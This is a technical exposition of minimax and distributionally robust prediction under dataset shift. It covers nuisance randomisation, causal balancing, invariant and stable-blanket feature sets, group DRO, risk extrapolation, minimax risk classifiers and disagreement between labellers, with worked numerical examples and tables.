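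This argument assumes that the modeller knows nothing about which groups are harder to predict. A modeller who did know could collect more cases from those groups. For a continuous input, "uniform" also depends on the scale, since a sample that is uniform in age isn't uniform in the logarithm of age. As the table shows, uniform inputs aren't the best choice for a misspecified model.

### Why an uninformative cue gives the highest Bayes risk

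When the association between a cue and the label Y shifts, unlimited data and a flexible model no longer remove the problem. Suppose the inputs consist of a stable part S and a shifting part Z, and the joint distribution of S and Y is the same in every environment. Let h be the Bayes risk of predicting Y from S alone.

A predictor that sees both S and Z can ignore Z, so no environment has a Bayes risk above h. An environment where Z adds no information about Y once S is known has a Bayes risk of exactly h, so it is least favourable. Its Bayes predictor uses only S and has risk h in every environment, so that predictor is minimax-optimal. The argument works for any proper scoring rule.

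It requires the environment set to contain, or at least approach, such an environment. This is why the S-only predictor was no longer minimax in the running example when the agreement probability a ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

The condition also differs slightly from independence between Z and the label. In the running example, the two cues are independent given the label, so if Z is independent of the label, it also adds no information about the label once S is known. In other problems, a cue that is independent of the label can still be informative when combined with other inputs.

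### The nuisance-randomised environment

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, study environments that differ only in how the label y relates to a nuisance z, such as the background of a photograph. The label frequencies and the distribution of inputs given y and z stay fixed. Among these environments, their nuisance-randomised environment makes z independent of y. If the task is to tell cows from penguins, for example, a cow is as likely as a penguin to appear on snow.

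Training there isn't always enough, because an input can mix the label with the nuisance. In one of their examples, y is a standard normal variable, and the nuisance is z = ay plus noise of variance 0.5, where a can be any real number. The inputs are x₁ = y − z and x₂ = y + z, with added noise of variance 1.5 and 0.5. In the sum x₁ + x₂ the nuisance cancels out. The squared errors of the best predictors of each kind are:

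| Predictor | a = 1 | a = −1 | a = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at a = 1 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 12.85 |
| Trained with z randomised, uses x₁ and x₂ | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.58 |
| Trained with z randomised, uses only x₁ + x₂ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ignores the inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The randomised environment here keeps the variance that z has at a = 1. Randomising z greatly reduces the damage, but the risk of the predictor that uses both inputs freely is still unbounded.

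How poorly the predictor trained at a = 1 performs at a = −1 also depends on the scoring rule. Its squared error there is lower than that of a predictor that ignores the inputs. But if each predictor forecasts a normal distribution and is scored by log loss, the one trained at a = 1 does worse, with a loss of 2.23 against 1.42. It forecasts a variance of only 0.18, and log loss penalises this overconfidence.

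Puli and colleagues deal with mixed inputs by restricting the predictor to what they call an uncorrelating representation. This is a function r(x) such that, in the randomised environment, z gives no further information about y once r(x) is known. The sum x₁ + x₂ is one. They prove three results, all for log loss:

- A predictor trained on an uncorrelating representation in the randomised environment is never worse, in any environment, than one that ignores the inputs.
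- Suppose one uncorrelating representation makes all the others redundant, in the sense that they add no information about the label once it and z are known. It then has the lowest risk of them all in every environment. To find a representation that performs equally well, the modeller can maximise the information about the label in the randomised environment.
- If the full input x is itself uncorrelating and the nuisance–label relationships are diverse enough, the Bayes predictor of the randomised environment is minimax-optimal.

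### The balanced environment and its proof

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, prove a similar theorem without assuming that the nuisance is recorded. They assume that the label Y and a hidden variable Z together produce the input X, through a one-to-one function plus noise, and that this mechanism is the same in every environment. The adversary can change the label frequencies and the distribution of Z given Y. In the balanced environment, all m labels are equally common and Z is independent of Y. They also assume that Y and Z can be recovered from X separately with independent errors, which ensures that Y and Z are also independent given X in this environment.

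The last assumption concerns diversity. For every environment where Y and Z are dependent, there has to be another environment in which its Bayes predictor does worse than guessing, which here means giving each label probability 1/m. The theorem then states that the Bayes predictor of the balanced environment has the lowest worst-case log loss of all the Bayes predictors in the set. The proof has four steps:

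1. In any environment, the log loss of the balanced predictor minus that of guessing is the average of ln(P(Y) / P(Y | X)), where both probabilities come from the balanced environment.
2. Because of the two independence assumptions, this ratio is the same if Z is also known. By Bayes' rule it equals P(X | Z) / P(X | Y, Z). Averaging its logarithm over X for fixed Y and Z gives minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be positive. The balanced predictor is therefore at least as good as guessing for every combination of Y and Z, however common the adversary makes it.
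3. Guessing has a log loss of ln m in every environment. The worst-case loss of the balanced predictor is therefore at most ln m, while that of any predictor from an environment where Y and Z are dependent is higher.
4. All environments with equally common labels and an independent Z have the same Bayes predictor.

Only the second step relies on a special property of log loss. With two labels, that step also holds for the Brier score, but for a different reason. Fix Z, and let q be the balanced predictor's forecast that Y = 1. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, q(1 − q)² is at most (1 − q)/4. In the balanced environment, a fraction q of the cases with forecast q have label 1, and the average forecast is 1/2. The average Brier score among cases with label 1 is therefore twice the average of q(1 − q)², which is at most 2 × (1/2)/4 = 1/4, the score from guessing. The same bound holds for label 0.

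The step fails with three labels. Suppose label A always produces one finding, label B always produces another, and label C produces each of them half the time. After either finding, the balanced predictor gives probability 1/3 to C and 2/3 to the label that always produces that finding. If the adversary makes C very common, the predictor's multiclass Brier score approaches 8/9, which is worse than the 2/3 from a uniform guess that gives each label probability 1/3. Under log loss the balanced predictor is no worse, because its loss approaches ln 3, the same as for the uniform guess.

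Even with two labels, the guarantee of Puli and colleagues may not carry over to Brier risk if the labels are unequally frequent. Suppose 90% of patients are sick in every environment. An old scanner shows nothing useful, while a new one shows a sign in five ninths of sick patients and never in healthy ones. The randomised predictor forecasts a 0.9 probability of sickness for the old scanner. For the new scanner, it forecasts 1 with the sign and 0.8 without. If the adversary sends nearly all the sick patients to the new scanner and nearly all the healthy ones to the old, the predictor's Brier risk approaches 0.097, while a constant forecast of 0.9 has a risk of 0.090. The predictor's log loss approaches 0.320, below the constant forecast's 0.325, which is consistent with the theorem.

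### How strong is the diversity condition?

Adding environments can make the diversity condition fail, although Wang and colleagues describe it as requiring a large and varied set. In the running example, a predictor trained at a = 0.55 has a worst-case log loss of 0.63 and a worst-case Brier risk of 0.21, both better than guessing. The condition therefore fails, even though a = 0.5 is still the best training environment. It also usually fails when the set includes environments slightly different from the balanced one and the balanced predictor is clearly better than guessing in every environment. The simpler argument from the stable inputs covers the running example without this condition.

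The proof also leaves out environments where Z is independent of Y but the labels are not equally common. The diversity condition doesn't apply to them, and the last step covers only equal frequencies. Such an environment can be the better choice, as in the earlier label-shift example, where the minimax training prevalence under log loss was 48.3% rather than 50%. The proof has no such gap if the label frequencies can't change, as in the setting of Puli and colleagues.

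### Building the environment from data

Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), the method of Puli and colleagues, works only if the nuisance is recorded in the training data or can be computed from them. For chest X-rays, they used the parts of the image outside the lungs. The randomised environment can be constructed by training a generative model of x given y and z, drawing y and z independently, and generating new inputs. Alternatively, they keep the real cases and weight each by P(y)/P(y | z), using a model to estimate the denominator. At a = 0.9 in the running example, this gives a weight of 0.56 to cases where Z agrees with the label and 5 to the rest, so a tenth of the data carries half the weight. They then search for the most informative uncorrelating representation, with a penalty on any remaining information about the label in z. The 2021 experiments included coloured digits,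 photographs of birds and chest X-rays, and the X-ray models could still predict pneumonia when its association with the nuisance shifted strongly.

Wang and colleagues first have to infer Z, so they train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few hidden variables, on data from several environments. Their identification theorem requires more combinations of label and environment than there are unknown quantities describing Z. They use the inferred Z to compute how likely each label is, which is a version of the propensity score that statisticians use to compare treated and untreated patients. They then match each training case with several others that have different labels but similar scores.

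Matching every case perfectly with one from each other label gives full balance. With fewer matches, some dependence between the label and the hidden variable remains. Suppose there are ten labels and the hidden variable predicts one of them with probability 0.9. Matching each case with four others reduces that probability to 0.19, compared with 0.10 under full balance. Using more matches removes more of the dependence, but the matches are usually of lower quality.

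In their 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues tested the method on ColoredMNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training but is misleading in the test environment. With two labels, ordinary training reached 10.0% accuracy and balanced training 37.6%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Combining balancing with CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across environments, raised accuracy to 57.2%. The highest possible accuracy without using colour was 75%.

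On DomainBed, a collection of seven image benchmarks, balancing raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 68.2% with ordinary training and from 67.5% to 69.7% with CORAL. About three quarters of the first gain and nearly all of the second came from ColoredMNIST, where a single simple cue causes the shift. On VLCS, a set of realistic photographs, accuracy fell slightly. These results are average accuracies, so they don't directly test a claim about worst-case log loss.

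### Predicting from an invariant set of features

Instead of constructing a new environment, the modeller can drop the features whose relation to the label shifts. A set of features is invariant if the distribution of the label given those features is the same in every environment. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that the best predictor from an invariant set has the lowest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share this conditional distribution. Kühne and colleagues extend the theorem to every loss for which the mean is the only best forecast, including the Brier score and log loss for binary labels.

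The proof constructs a bad environment for any rival predictor. Write S for the invariant features and N for all the others. Take any distribution Q in the family and build a new one in two steps:

1. Keep the joint distribution of S and the label as it is in Q.
2. Draw N independently of both, with the same distribution that N has in Q.

The new distribution, called the product distribution, has the same conditional distribution of the label given S, so it belongs to the family. In it, N is pure noise. For each fixed value of N, the rival is just a function of S, and no function of S has a lower risk than the invariant predictor. The rival's risk in the product distribution is therefore at least as high as the invariant predictor's risk in Q. Since Q was arbitrary, the rival's worst-case risk is at least as high too. (The proof also needs the invariant predictor's worst-case risk to be finite,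 and a technical condition so that the product distribution has a density when the original does.)

Applying the construction to the running example at a = 0.9 makes Z independent of the stable cue and the label, which gives the environment a = 0.5. The theorem therefore resembles the argument about uninformative cues, but it also allows the distribution of S to change.

### Why invariance doesn't settle which features to use

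The theorem compares predictors over a family of distributions that depends on the chosen features. In the running example, the stable cue is an invariant set, but so is the empty set, because the label is always a fair coin flip. Forecasting 0.5 is therefore minimax over all distributions with a fair label, with a worst-case Brier risk of 0.25. Using the stable cue is minimax over the smaller family that also fixes the cue's relation to the label, with a worst-case risk of 0.1875. A modeller who knows that the stable cue is reliable shouldn't use the larger family, because it includes shifts that can't happen.

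Invariant sets can also leave out useful information. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) extended the approach with interventional distributions, which describe what would happen if someone set a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. The paper's surgery estimator takes a causal graph and a list of the variables whose mechanisms may change. It predicts the label as if someone had set those variables to their observed values, and conditions on the other inputs.

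Suppose the label Y affects both X₂ and X₁, X₂ also affects X₁, and only the mechanism of X₂ may change. The surgery predictor gives each label a probability proportional to P(y)P(x₁ | y, x₂), which omits the shifting factor P(x₂ | y). Training with X₂ randomised would produce the same predictor.

Three problems with this graph show how different the results can be. In all of them the only invariant set whose predictor needs no interventional distribution is uninformative about the label, so the invariant predictor is a constant:

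| Problem | Invariant predictor | Surgery predictor | Lowest worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ equals the label if X₂ = 0 and has a 10% error rate if X₂ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Van Ommen's diagnosis from pain and aspirin use | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.172 |
| New example with labels −1, 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.667 |

Neither predictor is minimax in van Ommen's problem. In the least favourable environment, 59% of sick patients and 41% of healthy ones take the drug, so the drug isn't independent of the disease. Randomising the drug would lower the Bayes risk from 0.172 to 0.167. There would be fewer patients without the symptom, whose diagnosis is certain, but those with the symptom would be easier to diagnose.

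Kühne and colleagues constructed the new example as a counterexample to the rule that Subbaswamy and colleagues use to choose between predictors. The labels −1, 0 and 1 are equally common. When X₂ = 1, the input X₁ is 0 if the label is −1 and 1 if the label is 0 or 1. When X₂ = 0, X₁ is a coin flip. The surgery predictor forecasts 0 when X₂ = 0. When X₂ = 1, it forecasts −1 if X₁ = 0 and 0.5 if X₁ = 1.

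The rule picks the candidate with the lowest error on held-out training data. In the training environment, X₂ equals 1 for three quarters of the cases labelled −1 or 1, so X₁ is often informative, and the surgery predictor has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.667 for always forecasting 0. If X₂ equals 1 only when the label is 0 at deployment, the surgery predictor forecasts 0.5 for those cases, with a squared error of 0.25, and 0 for the rest, with a squared error of 1. Its average error is (1 + 0.25 + 1)/3 = 0.75, so the rule picks the predictor with the higher worst-case risk. The optimality theorems of Subbaswamy and colleagues don't apply here because their assumptions don't hold.

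Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that using all the stable information can be suboptimal. The modeller therefore needs either further conditions or a direct comparison of worst-case risks.

### The stable blanket

Kühne and colleagues study conditions under which one particular invariant set is the right choice. They start from a causal graph in which the adversary can change the mechanisms of certain inputs but not that of the label. They exclude every direct effect of the label that the adversary can change, along with everything downstream of it. The stable blanket then consists of:

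- the direct causes of the label;
- its remaining direct effects;
- the other direct causes of those effects.

In a medical setting, a direct effect might be a blood marker that no one manipulates. The marker's other causes belong in the set because they help interpret it.

Among predictors that don't use the excluded inputs, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment. It is therefore never worse than a predictor based on the direct causes alone. In a linear simulation from the same paper, the predictor based on the direct causes has a squared error of 0.16 whatever the adversary does. Adding one unmanipulated effect of the label as an input reduces the error to 0.083.

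To show that the stable blanket is also minimax among all predictors, Kühne and colleagues assume strong interventions. This means that for every environment, the set contains a second one where the stable blanket has the same distribution but the excluded inputs add no information about the label. As in the product-distribution argument, any other predictor has at least as high a risk in the second environment as the stable-blanket predictor has in the first.

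The assumption holds if the adversary can replace each manipulable effect of the label with independent noise, and if no unmanipulated effect of the label lies downstream of a manipulable one. An example is a set of questionnaires and sensor readings that don't influence one another. The assumption usually fails if the adversary can only make small changes, because the excluded inputs then stay informative.

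The condition on the graph fails in all three problems in the table because X₁ depends on both the label and the manipulable X₂. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for squared error, every graph that violates the condition has some model in which the stable blanket isn't minimax. But in the new example the stable blanket is minimax even though the graph violates the condition, so the graph alone doesn't determine whether the stable blanket is minimax.

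### An adversary with its own aims

Like the insurer's customers, people who react to a predictor usually have aims of their own. Kühne and colleagues give a real example from credit scoring in the United States, where companies charged applicants a fee to be added as authorised users to a stranger's well-managed credit card account. This improved applicants' credit records but did not make them more likely to repay. They cite an estimate that one such account would move 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced it would exclude these accounts, but it later reduced their weight instead, after warnings that exclusion might break a rule protecting spouses.

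Here the applicant wants a high score and incurs a cost for changing the inputs. The stable blanket is still at least as good as the direct causes. In each environment, both predictors' average forecast equals the true average of the label, so the applicant's best choice is the same under both, as long as the cost doesn't depend on the predictor. In any given environment, the stable blanket has lower or equal risk.

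With other aims the order can reverse. Suppose someone can set an input X₁ to 0 or 1, which makes the probability of the label 1/2 or 1/3. A second input, X₂, reveals the label if X₁ = 1 and is always 0 otherwise. The two predictors have these Brier risks:

| Predictor | X₁ = 0 | X₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause only (X₁) | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| Stable blanket (X₁ and X₂) | 0.25 | 0 |

The stable blanket is at least as good as the direct cause in both environments. But suppose the person choosing the environment wants the average squared forecast to be as small as possible. With the direct cause as predictor, this average is 1/4 at X₁ = 0 and 1/9 at X₁ = 1, so the person chooses X₁ = 1 and the modeller's risk is 0.222. With the stable blanket, the averages are 1/4 and 1/3, so the person chooses X₁ = 0 and the risk is 0.25. The person's aim is artificial, but the example shows that a predictor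 with no higher risk in any environment can still lead to a worse result if it changes which environment people choose.

### A test in a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also tested their approach on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and sensors at three positions. The label was whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeded 12,500. The inputs were the three colour settings and the infrared and visible-light readings at the second and third positions. After measuring the label, they adjusted an infrared lamp and a polarising filter that affect only the third position, to change how its readings relate to the label.

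The researchers trained random forests on 10,000 observations from each of three environments. A simulated opponent then picked the environment in which a predictor's average forecast was lowest. It could choose from up to 24 of 49 candidate environments, starting with those most similar to a reference environment. It based its choice on 500 observations per environment, and they measured the squared error on another 500.

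The opponent could shift the average forecast substantially only when the predictor used all seven inputs. This predictor also had the highest error when there were many environments to choose from. A predictor that used only the colour settings was stable, but it was less accurate in the reference environment than predictors that also used the second position's readings.

This was surprising only under the graph that the device's documentation suggested, in which the colour settings are the whole stable blanket. Statistical tests contradicted that graph by showing that readings at different positions remained related after accounting for the colour settings. Kühne and colleagues suggest that a hidden influence, such as background light, affects all the sensors. Adding that influence to the graph puts the readings at the second position in the stable blanket.

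The data-driven method found this set without using a graph. It tested all 128 subsets of the inputs, kept those whose relation to the label didn't detectably differ between the training environments, and then kept the most accurate of these. Only one subset, the colour settings plus both readings at the second position, passed both filters. The predictor using this subset had the lowest error whenever the opponent could choose from at least five environments.

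The experiment probably understates the danger of using all the inputs. Of the 24 environments the opponent could reach, only five reversed the training pattern of the lamp or the filter, and only mildly. The 25 environments it could not reach all reversed at least one of these patterns, mostly more strongly.

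## How can the training environment be approximated from data?

NuRD and causal balancing need a record of the shifting cue or a way to infer it, while the stable blanket needs a causal graph or statistical tests for invariance. A modeller who has none of these but has labelled data from several environments can look for the mixture that minimises the maximum risk. With data from only one environment, the modeller has to construct the environment set from assumptions.

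### Finding the mixture weights

Suppose K environments have labelled data, and environment e gets weight wₑ, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. As in the game with two hospitals, mixing environments doesn't change a predictor's worst-case risk, so

max over e of Rₑ(f) = max over w of Σ wₑRₑ(f).

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare finitely many "worlds" instead of searching over infinitely many mixtures. Each world pairs one distribution of inputs with one person's way of labelling them, so five hospitals and three radiologists give 15 worlds.

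If the modeller can use any predictor, the best weights are those of the least favourable mixture. At these weights, every environment with positive weight has the same risk, and no environment with zero weight has a higher risk. The modeller can therefore check proposed weights by training on the mixture they define and comparing the predictor's risk in each environment.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the maximum risk over predefined groups of data. Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2019. The algorithm behind it alternates between the two players:

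1. Train a predictor on the mixture with the current weights.
2. Estimate its risk in each environment.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(η × risk), where η is the step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Return to the first step.

In the running example, suppose 90% of the data come from a hospital where the shifting cue Z agrees with the label with probability a = 0.9, and 10% from one where a = 0.1. Pooling the data amounts to training at a = 0.82, and the resulting predictor has a Brier risk of 0.088 at the large hospital and 0.445 at the small one. With η = 1, the weights become proportional to 0.9 × exp(0.088) and 0.1 × exp(0.445), so the small hospital's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.137. Further rounds give:

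| Rounds | Weight on a = 0.1 | Equivalent to training at | Risk at a = 0.9 | Risk at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | a = 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0.137 | a = 0.790 | 0.093 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.299 | a = 0.661 | 0.127 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 0.421 | a = 0.563 | 0.161 | 0.218 |
| 20 | 0.489 | a = 0.509 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Limit | 0.500 | a = 0.500 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Larger steps converge faster up to a point, but with η above about 11, the weights overshoot one half by more each time and never settle. In the extreme case, the modeller retrains entirely on whichever hospital currently has the higher risk, alternating between a = 0.1 and a = 0.9, and the worst-case risk stays at 0.591.

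To avoid such jumps, Venkatesh and colleagues suggest minimising a smoothed maximum,

τ ln Σ exp(Rₑ(f)/τ),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most τ ln K. Each training step then follows a weighted average of the environments' gradients. For the pooled predictor, 59% of the weight goes to the small hospital when τ = 1, and 97% when τ = 0.1.

### What convergence requires

For losses between 0 and 1, a standard result on exponential weights gives a guarantee. Over T rounds starting from equal weights, the adversary's average payoff is at most

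ln K/(ηT) + η/8

below what the best single environment would have given against the same predictors. In each round the modeller trains the best predictor for the current mixture, so the payoff is that mixture's Bayes risk, which never exceeds the value of the game. It follows that no environment's risk, averaged over the T predictors, exceeds the value by more than the expression above. Because the Brier score is convex in the forecast, a predictor that averages all T forecasts does at least as well. With two environments, 1,000 rounds and a step size of 0.074, its worst-case risk is within 0.019 of the minimum.

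Log loss has no upper bound, so the modeller would first have to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. The argument also depends on knowing the risks. In practice the modeller has to estimate them, and the estimate for a small environment can be poor.

Neural networks don't satisfy the conditions of this argument. The Brier score is convex in the forecast but not in a network's parameters, so training may not find the best predictor for a mixture. Practical versions usually take one gradient step between updates to the mixture weights and keep the final network, instead of averaging the forecasts of the networks from every step.

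A large network can also fit every training case in every environment. When it does, the training risks are all close to zero and the weights hardly change, even if the risks on new cases differ widely. If both training risks in the example were 0.001, the small hospital's weight would stay at 0.10. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stressed regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

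### Environments outside the mixtures

Reweighting can't produce an environment outside the range of the training environments. Suppose the two hospitals have a = 0.7 and a = 0.9. The least favourable mixture puts all its weight on a = 0.7. The predictor trained there has a risk of 0.164 at that hospital and 0.115 at the other, so its maximum risk on the training environments is 0.164, but its risk at a = 0.1 is 0.311. The predictor that uses only the stable cue S has a lower risk whenever a is below about 0.60, but its risk is 0.1875 at both hospitals, so it looks worse on the available data.

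Negative weights can extend the range. Risk in this example is a linear function of a, so for any predictor f,

2 × (risk at a = 0.7) − (risk at a = 0.9) = risk at a = 0.5.

Minimising the left-hand side gives the S-only predictor, even though Z is informative at both hospitals. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes some existing methods that work in a similar way. Risk extrapolation penalises differences in risk between environments. DRIG, from *Causality-oriented robustness*, starts from the risk in a reference environment and adds γ times the average amount by which the risks in other environments exceed it. With a = 0.9 as the reference and γ = 2, this is exactly the expression above.

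The modeller still has to decide how far to extrapolate. In this example, γ = 1 is the same as training at a = 0.7, and γ = 4 is the same as training at a = 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.591 at a = 0.9. Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. If the risk estimates for the hospitals have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the extrapolated estimate is 0.022 at a = 0.5 and 0.05 at a = 0.1.

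### Shifts in directions the data never show

Extrapolation works here because the hospitals differ in a, the quantity that will change later. S agrees with the label 75% of the time at both hospitals, but that doesn't show it will at a third. Arjovsky calls generalisation to new distributions unsolvable without assumptions about the task. A linear example shows what the data don't determine.

Suppose Y = bX + noise, and the least-squares coefficient of Y on X in the training data is 0.5. This could be the effect of X on Y, so that b = 0.5. Or X might have no effect, with a hidden factor producing the whole association. Or b could be 1, with a hidden factor lowering the coefficient by 0.5. If no training environment shifts X from outside, all three explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

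The difference matters if X shifts later. For a shift with mean square s, a predictor wX has the risk

(b − w)²s + (0.5 − w)² + constant,

where the constant is the same for every w. If the modeller knows only that b lies between −1 and 1, the worst case of the first term is (1 + |w|)²s. The worst-case risks, leaving out the constant, are:

| Mean square of the shift, s | Least squares, w = 0.5 | Ignoring X, w = 0 | Best w | Risk at best w |
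|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 10.25 | 0 | 10.25 |

The general version in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) allows many inputs. The worst-case risk is then the maximum over every causal model that fits the training data and every permitted shift. The best predictor uses the usual robust solution along directions that shifted in training. If shifts in other directions may be large, it gives those directions no weight. Its worst-case risk still grows in proportion to the mean square of the new shifts, because an ignored input may affect the label. Without a limit on the size of the causal coefficients, the worst-case risk can be infinite.

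Kostin and colleagues also tested these ideas on gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on unperturbed cells and cells with one of the three input genes switched off, and tested on data with different shares of cells in which another input gene was switched off. When the test data contained only the intervention seen in training, the best methods were DRIG and anchor regression, which penalises errors that the environment predicts. As the share of unseen interventions grew, both fell further behind the method that allowed for unseen directions. The theorem doesn't guarantee this success on real data, because the theory assumes a linear model.

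### Environment sets from feature averages

With one labelled sample there are no environments to mix, so minimax risk classifiers define the environment set by feature averages instead. A feature is a function Φ(x, y) of an input and a label, such as one that equals 1 if a cue agrees with the label and 0 otherwise. The set contains every distribution whose feature averages lie within a tolerance λ of the sample averages τ. The adversary may change everything else, including how common each input is, whereas Farnia and Tse's adversary had to keep the sample's distribution of inputs.

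Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, use zero–one loss. Their classifier picks the label with the highest weighted sum of features, μ·Φ(x, y), and chooses the coefficients μ to minimise

1 − τ·μ + λ·|μ| + max over x and C of [Σ μ·Φ(x, y) − 1] / |C|.

Here C is any non-empty set of labels, |C| is the number of labels in it, and the sum runs over the labels y in C. The minimum equals the worst-case error rate.

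With two labels and one cue, this is a short calculation. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in 75% of the sample and the tolerance is 0.05. For μ between 0 and 1, the last term is (μ − 1)/2, so the expression is 0.5 − 0.2μ. Above 1, the last term is μ − 1, and the expression is 0.3μ. The minimum is therefore 0.3, at μ = 1. This is the right value because a classifier that follows the cue is wrong whenever the cue is, and the adversary can make the cue wrong up to 30% of the time. If the tolerance is above 0.25, the cue may be no better than chance, so the best coefficient is 0 and the classifier ignores the cue.

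This bound on the error rate holds if the true distribution lies in the set. Data from one place can't establish that for another. In the pooled data from the two hospitals in the running example, S agrees with the label 75% of the time and Z agrees 82% of the time. With a negligible tolerance, the classifier follows Z and the bound is 18%, but the classifier's error rate at the hospital with a = 0.1 is 90%. To include that hospital in the set, the modeller needs a tolerance of 0.72 for Z. The classifier then follows only S, and the bound is 25% if S's average is fixed.

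Even without shift, the tolerance has to cover sampling error. The 2025 experiments set the regularisation parameter to 0.01, which makes each tolerance 0.01 times the feature's standard deviation. This tolerance is 2.2 standard errors of an average over 50,000 cases, but only 0.7 over 5,000.

These classifiers are harder to train than ordinary ones because the objective is a maximum over inputs, not an average that random batches can approximate. The problem can be written as a linear program with one constraint for each pairing of a training case with a non-empty set of labels. Each case therefore has 1,023 constraints when there are ten labels, and about 1.3 × 10^30 when there are 100.

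Most of these constraints don't affect the solution, so the 2025 algorithm starts with a few constraints and features, solves the small problem, adds up to 400 of the most violated constraints and 400 of the most useful missing features, and repeats. To find the most violated constraint for a training case, it sorts the labels by score and adds them one at a time for as long as this increases the last term of the objective, which avoids checking every set of labels. When the algorithm stops, the largest remaining violations limit how far the computed worst-case error can be from the true minimum.

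Bondugula and colleagues compared its training time with that of earlier methods for the same classifiers. The table uses the faster earlier method where two finished:

| Dataset | Labels | Earlier method, seconds | New algorithm, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| House16 | 2 | 94 | 7.1 |
| Yearbook | 2 | 330 | 38 |
| Real-sim | 2 | 57,000 | 19,000 |
| MNIST | 10 | 180,000 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 120,000 | 4,200 |
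| CIFAR-100 | 100 | did not finish | 97,000 |

The paper describes the speedup with many labels as around a hundredfold, but the largest ratio in its table of times is 72, for MNIST. CIFAR-100 still took 27 hours with the new algorithm. For image datasets, the inputs were features from an existing neural network. The comparison measures speed and doesn't test the classifiers under dataset shift.

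### When the test inputs are known

When the modeller has unlabelled inputs from the target environment, importance weighting can be used under covariate shift. It weights each training case by P_test(x)/P_train(x), which can give a few cases most of the influence. Suppose children make up 10 of 1,000 training cases but half of the target patients. Each child then gets a weight of 50 and each adult about 0.5, so the ten children carry half the total weight. By a common measure, the effective sample size is only about 40.

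*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* shows that importance weighting corresponds to one end of a range of assumptions, where the reweighted training averages are assumed to hold for the target inputs. At the other, more cautious end, the adversary only has to match the averages on the training inputs. Under log loss with two labels, the cautious predictor multiplies a linear score by P_train(x)/P_test(x) to get the log-odds. With a score of 3, the forecast is 0.95 for an input that is equally common in both environments, 0.68 for one that is four times as common in the target, and 0.54 for one that is twenty times as common.

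When there are many inputs, training and target data may hardly overlap, so nearly all these forecasts can end up close to 0.5. The paper therefore lets the modeller assume that the averages for some groups of features carry over further than those for other groups. In a simulated example with 100 points and 5% noise in the labels, log loss on the test data fell as the assumed range widened, then rose when the range covered the whole test distribution. The best range depends on the labels in regions where the modeller has few or none, so the modeller can't determine it from the training data.

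### When labellers disagree

More data also may not help when people disagree about the labels. Suppose two radiologists give different diagnoses for 20% of chest X-rays, and nobody knows whose labels the classifier will be judged against at deployment. On each disputed image, the classifier can agree with at most one radiologist. Its error rates against the two radiologists therefore add up to at least 20%, so the larger is at least 10%, however many images the training set contains.

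Venkatesh and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for zero–one loss. For any level of disagreement between 0 and 1, they construct a set of labellers for which no learning algorithm can guarantee an excess error below half that level. Disagreement is the largest average total variation distance between any two labellers in the set. For fixed labels, this distance is how often the two labellers differ.

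The theorem guarantees that such a set exists, but not every set behaves this way. Suppose two labellers both choose diagnosis A with probability 0.8 for every image, and otherwise one chooses B and the other chooses C. Their disagreement is 0.2, but always predicting A is optimal for both, so there is no excess error.

The unavoidable loss depends on the scoring rule. In the two-radiologist example, a forecast of 0.5 on the disputed images gives a Brier risk of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 against either radiologist, and no forecast does better in the worst case. Under log loss, the corresponding minimum is 0.139.

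Covariate shift can raise this minimum without changing how anyone labels an image. Suppose the radiologists disagree on half of the images of children and on no others. They then disagree on 5% of images at a hospital where 10% of patients are children, and on 30% at a hospital where 60% are. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect, because the inputs determine how much of the disagreement shows up.

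Disagreement is easy to measure when several people label the same cases. For ten labellers, about 375 cases are enough to estimate the largest pairwise disagreement to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If individual labellers are inconsistent, the observed disagreement rate overstates the distance between them, so it is a cautious estimate. The paper's experiments use only simulated data.

### Making environments from one sample

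Yang and colleagues try to recover a stable predictor from a single distribution, with no environment labels. They assume that the label is Y = g₀(X) + ε, where g₀ is the causal predictor and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The inputs X may include effects of the label, as long as g₀ doesn't use them. The mean squared error of g₀ is then the same for cases with low and high predictions. The error of a predictor that relies on an effect of the label may differ between these groups.

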